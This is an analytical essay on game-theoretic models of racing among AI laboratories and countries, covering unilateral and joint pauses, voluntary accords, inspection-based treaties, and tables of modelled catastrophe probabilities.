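With Gan's numbers, the right side is 8.3 percent. A racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if it improves safety at least 33 times as much as the three laboratories would require if they decided together.

| Who limits capability research | Share of compute | First arrival | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | month 18 | 75% |
| One laboratory, while two respond | 0.06% and 35% | about month 20 | 57% |
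| All three, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | month 30 | 47% |
| All three, with no deadline | 0.06% | month 69 | 6% |

A rule of restraint achieves about a quarter as much when one laboratory adopts it alone as when it binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about leading by example, because rivals in their model slow down when a firm credibly commits to safety. The laboratories in Gan's model also slow down, but only from 50 to 35 percent.

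Gan attributes most of the haste to the prize, because removing the prize alone would lower the risk to 12 percent. That conclusion follows partly from the choice of κ, which Gan set so that racing laboratories would put half of their compute into research. Discounting and the shared hazard alone could not produce a share that high. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, and the prize accounts for less than half of the difference on average.

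Rivalry strengthens the case for a binding limit here only if safety research progresses during the delay, because V would otherwise be negative. Also, the common rule caps the research share while letting the takeoff finish, rather than imposing a permanent ceiling.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race. Audits could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. But when every laboratory's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent in Gan's model, the laboratories respond by putting 75 percent of compute into research, and the risk falls only to 54 percent.

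### When rivals stop by themselves

Companies may stop without a law if the danger is high enough and they can see what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that face a step hazard and cannot restart once they stop. Suppose a unit of progress raises a firm's own profit by 40 percent and lowers its rival's by 30 percent. If the two advanced together, each would gain about 10 percent per unit, so if they decided jointly, they would stop when the hazard reached 10 percent per unit. Under Fudenberg and Koh's stopping condition, competing firms continue until the hazard reaches 40 percent, because each judges the next step as if its rival will stay where it is.

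The firms stop there if each sees immediately when the other has stopped. If they find out too slowly, or if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection can even backfire when trust is moderate, because a firm may then wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) replace the step hazard with a state hazard that arises only when the most advanced firm gets ahead of a rising safety threshold. Firms can pause and restart. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed, and suppose that a year of development at full speed affects profits as before. If g is one half, a firm that races gains an extra 20 percent of profit a year while its rival keeps pace with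 the safety threshold, but only 5 percent if the rival races too.

Those two figures are the model's cutoffs when the hazard above the threshold is constant. Below 5 percent a year, the firms always race. Between 5 and 20 percent, both racing and keeping pace with safety are equilibria, so which one happens depends on the firms' expectations. Above 20 percent, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium. The firms count only lost profits, so they would restrain themselves more readily if they also cared about the deaths.

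Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with a discount rate of 15 percent, restraint can hold if the rival notices within three years and four months when the hazard is 10 percent a year, but only within about eight months when it is 6 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track companies' unreleased models.

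Restraint works in this model when the limit rises with safety knowledge. Under the same assumptions, a permanently fixed ceiling would eventually fail, because the safety threshold would move further above it each year until a firm could break the ceiling and race for years without danger. If safety made no progress, a fixed ceiling could survive, but the two cutoffs would rise to 10 and 40 percent.

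### A limit on one side

A government that limits only its own companies may lower the risk they pose but raise the world's total risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) adds a foreign follower that is six months behind the leader and does half as much for safety. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from what it learns from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower learns less and less from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

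The table gives the risk of a catastrophe in either country while the follower races. In the middle column, the first country to finish the takeoff ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI defensively. In the right column, each country remains dangerous until it finishes its own takeoff.

| What the leader does | First to finish ends all danger | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
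| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Obeys a monthly hazard ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Puts 5% of compute into capability and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |

The hazard ceiling does harm because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to reach the same level. An early pause uses up the lead while models are still fairly safe. If the follower stays dangerous after the leader has finished, only the rule that combines slow research with more safety work helps much, and even that leaves a risk of 86 percent.

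Gan does not consider a permanent one-sided ceiling, but the same equations can be used to make a rough estimate of its effect. If the leader stopped for good at the Automated Coder, the follower would overtake it after a year and finish after about four. The chance of catastrophe would be a little over 60 percent, compared with 2.7 percent if both countries stopped there and 80 percent if they raced. The risk is lower than in a race only because Gan's follower is slow without a leader to copy.

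### Why agreements get harder to keep

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). That month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen on 19 November they agreed on "minimum guardrails", although Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). Neither the safety channel nor the guardrails cap training compute.

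In a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a safety treaty was "fanciful" because breaking out of it would be too easy. Gan's model can be used to calculate how easy breakout must be for such a treaty to fail. Two countries agree to pause capability research and continue safety research. The payoffs, which are assumed rather than derived from evidence, are 2.5 for each country if both comply and 1.0 for each if both race. If one country advances in secret and the other never responds, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6.

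Suppose that inspectors detect a secret programme with probability p before the follower catches up with the paused leader. If they do, the other country restarts its own research, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating is then worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, so p must be at least 32 percent to make it no better than complying. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so inspections that take 31 months on average to uncover a breach are enough to reach that probability.

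Better inspections cost more, and a country will not spend more on them than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At Gan's assumed prices, 1.5 buys inspections that uncover a breach in 18 months on average. Both conditions hold only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months.

Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes the same gap faster. The payoff in the table is net of inspection costs.

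| Month of the pause | Time to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must be able to find a breach | Payoff from complying (racing = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9, although neither country has advanced. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the leader's level of safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. If compute doubles every three months, it lasts only until month 10.9.

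Deterring a breach is much easier than preventing one. With the cheapest inspections sufficient to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would cost each country 5.2 at the start of the pause, over three times what the agreement is worth to it.

China may also be a stronger rival than the follower in Gan's model, whose own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. Parrack's estimate of the compute gap implies 11 percent for China, and in Gan's results for similar rivals, the agreement ends between months 2.5 and 8.

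If governments believe the risks in Gan's takeoff model, where racing carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first, a country that discovered cheating would rather wait than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be credible.

Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. In the model, a follower that cheated throughout a three-year pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish the takeoff first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

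### What a permanent ceiling would need

Unlike a permanent ceiling, a temporary pause eventually leaves little to gain from cheating. Near the end of a three-year pause, a country doing secret research no longer has time to catch up before the other country restarts. If inspections cost half as much as assumed, the agreement holds until that stage. A permanent ceiling has no restart date, and the reward for cheating keeps growing.

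In the long run, the time needed to catch up would halve every year, because Gan assumes that growing compute doubles research capacity annually. The cost of inspections would have to halve every year as well. Safety research could not make up for this indefinitely. Even if complying carried no risk of catastrophe, the agreement would need a catch-up time of about three months.

The deadline disappears if the number of chips also stops growing. The follower would then always need at least 12 months to catch up, and the same inspections would remain sufficient. A permanent ceiling between rival states therefore needs a limit on total installed compute, not just on the size of training runs. That would reduce growth much more, since in Restrepo's model output eventually depends on all the compute in the economy. The ceiling might still fail if researchers secretly found better algorithms, which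 would shorten the catch-up time without any new chips.
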